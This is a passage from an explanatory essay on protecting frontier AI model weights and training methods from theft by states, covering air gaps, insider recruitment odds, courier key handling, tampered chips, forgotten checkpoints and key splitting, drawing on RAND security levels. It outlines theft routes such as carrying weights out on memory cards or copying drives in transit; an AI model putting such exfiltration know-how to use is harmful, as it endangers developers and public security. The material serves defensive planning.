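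The laboratories also have stronger legal protection than AI companies. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment anyone creates it, whether or not an official has marked it. Anyone who discloses it in order to harm the United States can be imprisoned for life. The Energy Department decides who gets a clearance and can fine the companies that run its laboratories, as it did after 2006. Armed guards protect the sites. An AI company can dismiss a careless employee and sue a dishonest one. An individual who steals its trade secrets for a foreign government can be charged with economic espionage and imprisoned for up to 15 years, but model weights have no special legal status comparable to that of warhead designs.

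Some of this could change if the government classified the weights or owned the data centre, as Nevo has proposed for full-scale SL5 facilities. The company would then have the laboratories' legal protection, but also their hiring rules, which would exclude many of the researchers it depends on.

A company could use a connected twin for debugging, deliver weights by guarded courier, let staff query a model without access to its files, and provide terminals with no usable ports, all without new legal powers. The laboratories have done each of these or moved towards it. The history of Los Alamos suggests that closing the ports will take the most persistence, since they were still open there two years after the department had decided to get rid of removable storage.

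## Which thefts would a well-run air gap still not stop?

An air gap removes the network route out of a site, and an egress cap slows data leaving through a permitted cable. Neither stops a person from walking out with a disk or protects a secret small enough to fit under the cap. If a company isolated its network correctly, kept testing it for stray connections and let only 10 GB a year out of the Weight Enclave, a state that still wanted the model would turn to the company's staff, couriers and suppliers, look for a forgotten copy, or try to steal something smaller than the weights.

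### A copy in somebody's pocket

The weights are small enough for an employee to carry out on a storage device. Memory cards the size of a fingernail hold up to 2 TB, enough for the reference model at 16 bits per parameter. At 100 MB per second, writing a 500 GB copy takes 83 minutes.

Staff have taken large amounts of data from classified networks before. Chelsea Manning, the Army analyst charged over the WikiLeaks transfer, removed more than 700,000 documents in 2009 and 2010, largely on rewritable CDs. They included 250,000 diplomatic cables, which came to about 1.6 GB. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, wrote that he carried documents out of a site in Hawaii on small memory cards. A US House committee put the total at 1.5 million documents, but that figure is disputed, and nobody has published the volume in bytes. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied the Vault 7 hacking files from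 an isolated development network in 2016, probably onto a removable drive, though the medium was never publicly established. The CIA's internal review estimated the loss at between 180 GB and 34 TB.

Schulte's case is the closest to weight theft, because even the low estimate of what he took exceeds the 150 GB that a heavily compressed copy of the reference model might take up. The same review found that the network had no effective controls on removable media. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year later, and the reviewers thought the agency might still not have known if the files had gone secretly to another state.

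The main control is to limit how many people can copy the weights and to require two of them for every operation. For SL3, RAND suggests that at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an output-limited interface, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 can make copies. A simple calculation shows why these numbers matter. Suppose a state has a 1 per cent chance of recruiting any one employee, independently of the others. With n employees,

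chance of recruiting at least one = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

chance of recruiting at least two = 1 − 0.99ⁿ − n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

| People with access | At least one recruit | At least two recruits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

The 1 per cent is only an illustration, but the pattern holds for any small probability. Two recruits would also have to work the same shift, which lowers the figures in the last column further.

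The calculation understates the risk in one respect, because the second person need not be a recruit. A tired colleague may approve a request without reading it, and a recruited manager may decide who works with whom. States can also get their own agents hired, which RAND calls "candidate placement". RAND recommends screening everyone with access to the weights every six months and training staff to report odd behaviour. It cites a US Defense Department report which found that people had noticed something worrying before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases in which an employee was convicted of taking data, so in most cases they apparently had not.

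Searches at the door are a weaker control. The SL5 standard puts a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, at every entrance. This stops an intruder from following an employee in, but it doesn't stop someone from carrying a memory card that weighs less than a gram. RAND accepts that ensuring people carry no digital devices may become harder over time. It is more reliable to give staff nowhere to plug in a card and to keep stored weights encrypted, so that a copied file is unreadable. Technicians are the exception, since they open the machines to replace failed parts. A site should therefore destroy failed drives inside the boundary, even if the supplier wants them back under warranty.

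A thief might also use force. Robbers once entered a Chicago data centre, incapacitated the guard and stole servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. Thiergart and colleagues require guards to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets. Robbers could carry out a server in that time, so the remaining protection is encryption with keys that the machine loses when unplugged.

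### Shipments the company approves

Under the SL5 standard, weights move between sites on encrypted drives, so a courier has the company's permission to carry a complete model past every barrier. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, approve each transfer, with each approval covering a fixed number of copies.

The usual precaution is to send the decryption key by a separate route, and only after the receiving site confirms that the drive has arrived with its seals intact. A thief who steals the drive on the way cannot read it. But a thief could copy the drive in transit and put it back. No drive would be missing and the seals would look untouched, so the company would send the key. If the thief obtained that key years later, they could decrypt the copy. Changing the key would not help, because the old key would still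 decrypt the thief's copy.

A better arrangement avoids sending any secret key. A tamper-resistant module at the receiving site generates a pair of keys and releases only the public one, which can lock data but not unlock it. The sender encrypts the drive with a fresh key, then locks that key with the public one so that only the module can recover it. A spy could still trick the sender into using the spy's own public key, so two people should check the module's identity in person beforehand. The approvers also need to confirm the destination through a different channel from the one that brought the request, because the two-person rule doesn't help if both sign the same forged paperwork.

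### Tampered equipment

For decades, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to dozens of governments, and they weakened the machines' encryption. Some customers presumably handled the machines with great care, but that would not have fixed the encryption.

Tampered equipment behind an air gap cannot easily contact its maker, but it can undermine the defences from inside. An altered encryptor could produce keys that its maker can guess, and an altered counter could let out more data than the egress cap allows. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify an AI chip during manufacture could install a backdoor that bypasses all other security mechanisms.

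They recommend buying from several suppliers, examining critical components by X-ray and electrical tests, and testing a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Sampling works badly against a careful attacker. If a site inspects a fraction f of its chips and the attacker has altered k of them,

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a company inspects 1 per cent of its chips at random and five have been altered, it has about a 5 per cent chance of finding at least one, even if inspection always recognises an altered chip. An X-ray may well miss a subtle change to a circuit with billions of transistors. The company also cannot easily spread its orders among suppliers, because few firms make chips suitable for frontier training.

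The site can concentrate its checks on the devices that enforce its boundary. It may have tens of thousands of AI chips but only a few dozen encryptors, byte counters and key modules, so its staff can inspect every one and use two suppliers for each function. An altered AI chip inside the enclave would still have to get data past devices that the attacker did not alter. The attacker's best option is to corrupt both suppliers for a function, which an OC5 budget might allow.

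### Copies that nobody counted

An isolated network protects only the copies inside it. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state, so they can restart after a fault. A run that saves one every six hours for 90 days produces 360, and those from the last few weeks may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Researchers make more copies for tests, and engineers keep backups.

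The danger is greatest when a company isolates a model that it trained on ordinary servers, because it then has to find every copy made before the move. RAND gives examples of organisations that lost track of less secure copies. A US Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept records on 17.5 million people on a laptop that was stolen. Attackers took Uber's user data from backups outside its main systems. An unencrypted USB stick that a Heathrow Airport employee dropped in the street held details of security patrols and the arrangements for protecting the Queen.

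RAND treats centralising copies of the weights on a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other security measures. A register can count copies, but it lists only those made through the approved process, so staff also have to search storage for unregistered ones. A search for 2 TB files will miss a copy that a researcher compressed to 500 GB and split into pieces.

If the company sets up encryption before training starts, so that no checkpoint can be read without a key held in a hardware module, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including forgotten ones. This does not help with a copy that somebody decrypted and saved again, so the software that reads the weights must not have a function for saving them in readable form.

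### Keys

Several of these defences protect terabytes of weights with a 32-byte key, so the lab has to guard the key instead. Malware could leak the key over a covert channel, and an employee can write it on paper as 64 characters. A thief who has copied a drive in transit needs only that key to decrypt the weights.

The SL5 standard calls for storing keys in hardware and dividing control of them among several people, so that nobody knows a whole key. One method treats the key as the height at which a secret straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each custodian knows a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two custodians can draw the line and read off the key. A single point is compatible with every possible key, so one custodian alone learns nothing about it. A company can require three or more custodians by using a curve instead.

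The complete key is vulnerable when a machine uses it, because it has to exist somewhere at that moment. RAND describes attackers drilling into security chips, firing lasers at their transistors, and freezing a computer's memory so that the keys remain readable after a restart. These attacks need physical access, which a bribed technician has. Passwords can be stolen by simpler means. Attackers posing as night cleaners at Sumitomo Mitsui bank's London office once installed keystroke recorders, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

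### The training methods

A state with enough chips may not need the company's weights if it can learn how the company trains its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights" and report that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a rival that stole two years of unpublished improvements would need only an eighth of the computing to reach the same performance.

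The researchers point out that such knowledge has no natural "size defense", because some of the most important ideas are short. The experts at their workshop said that a breakthrough like the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

Even the bulkier methods take up far less space than the weights. A training program of 50,000 lines is about 2 MB, which could leave in under two hours under a cap of 10 GB a year. To keep the program inside for ten years, the company would need a cap of 200 KB a year. That is about 550 bytes a day, or some 90 words, for the whole enclave, and no research could continue under that limit.

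Ideas are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. The experts rated former employees as a risk that even amateurs could exploit.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartments, in which each group knows only its own part of the work. Against leading intelligence services, they would separate the compartments by encryption, so that a planted employee can reach only one. They add searches on leaving secure workspaces, compulsory holidays during which a replacement might notice irregularities, and "canary traps", in which the company gives different people slightly different false details so that a leak can be traced to its source.

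Each of these measures can fail. A search can't detect what someone has memorized, and a canary trap works only if the company sees the leaked version, which a state that stole it would keep secret. Internal AI assistants can defeat compartmentalization if they have access to everyone's code and reveal one group's work to another. The researchers consider complete isolation of methods extremely difficult and possibly infeasible.

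Stealing a method does less immediate damage than stealing weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and capable engineers, and rivals may discover the same idea independently within months. A company that can't afford to protect both therefore has reason to protect the weights first, but it should not expect the air gap to preserve its technical lead.

### Can anyone stop a top state operation?

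RAND's interviewees disagreed about what it would take to stop the strongest states. Their views ranged from SL3 being enough to nothing seriously hindering an OC5 operation. RAND doesn't give the arguments on each side, but its evidence suggests what they could be.

The case for SL3 is that it already contains most of the measures that would have stopped the known thefts. It keeps the weights in a few places, gives staff no direct way to copy them and requires two independent layers of defence. Schulte took his files from a network that lacked such controls. The measures at SL4 and SL5 slow research, and the interviewees disagreed about how much security they add. Some SL3 supporters may also doubt that states use the more exotic attacks. RAND notes that even some senior security experts are unaware of certain state tools or assume they are infeasible. At the workshop on training methods,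 some conventional cybersecurity experts questioned the value of advanced physical protection, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered it essential.

The pessimists can point to the number of routes. If a state has five independent ways to reach the weights and each has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent

Strong protection on four routes does not make up for neglecting the fifth. States can also spread the cost of their tools over many operations. The US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. Defenders do not know about some of the methods states use. IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers, by 1974, and the NSA already knew of it. Outside researchers did not publish it until the late 1980s. The CIA and NSA have failed to keep their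 own secrets, so a company has little reason to expect to do better.

The SL3 position is harder to defend. SL3 is designed to stop an insider with limited resources, but a state can give that insider money, special equipment and a forged shipment request. The thefts that became public are also a poor guide to those that didn't. But the most pessimistic view goes too far, because two-person rules, few copies and inspected boundary devices force a state to recruit more people and corrupt more suppliers, and each step adds a chance of discovery. Weights lose value with age, so a two-year delay may be nearly as good as prevention. The pessimists are much closer to being right about training methods, which one person can memorize.

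An intelligence service could test a finished site by attacking it with its own people and methods, including attempts to recruit staff. This would be a better test than more interviews, which are unlikely to settle the question. RAND already asks for testers with experience of such agencies at SL4 and above, though no test is likely to match the years and the billion dollars that define an OC5 operation.
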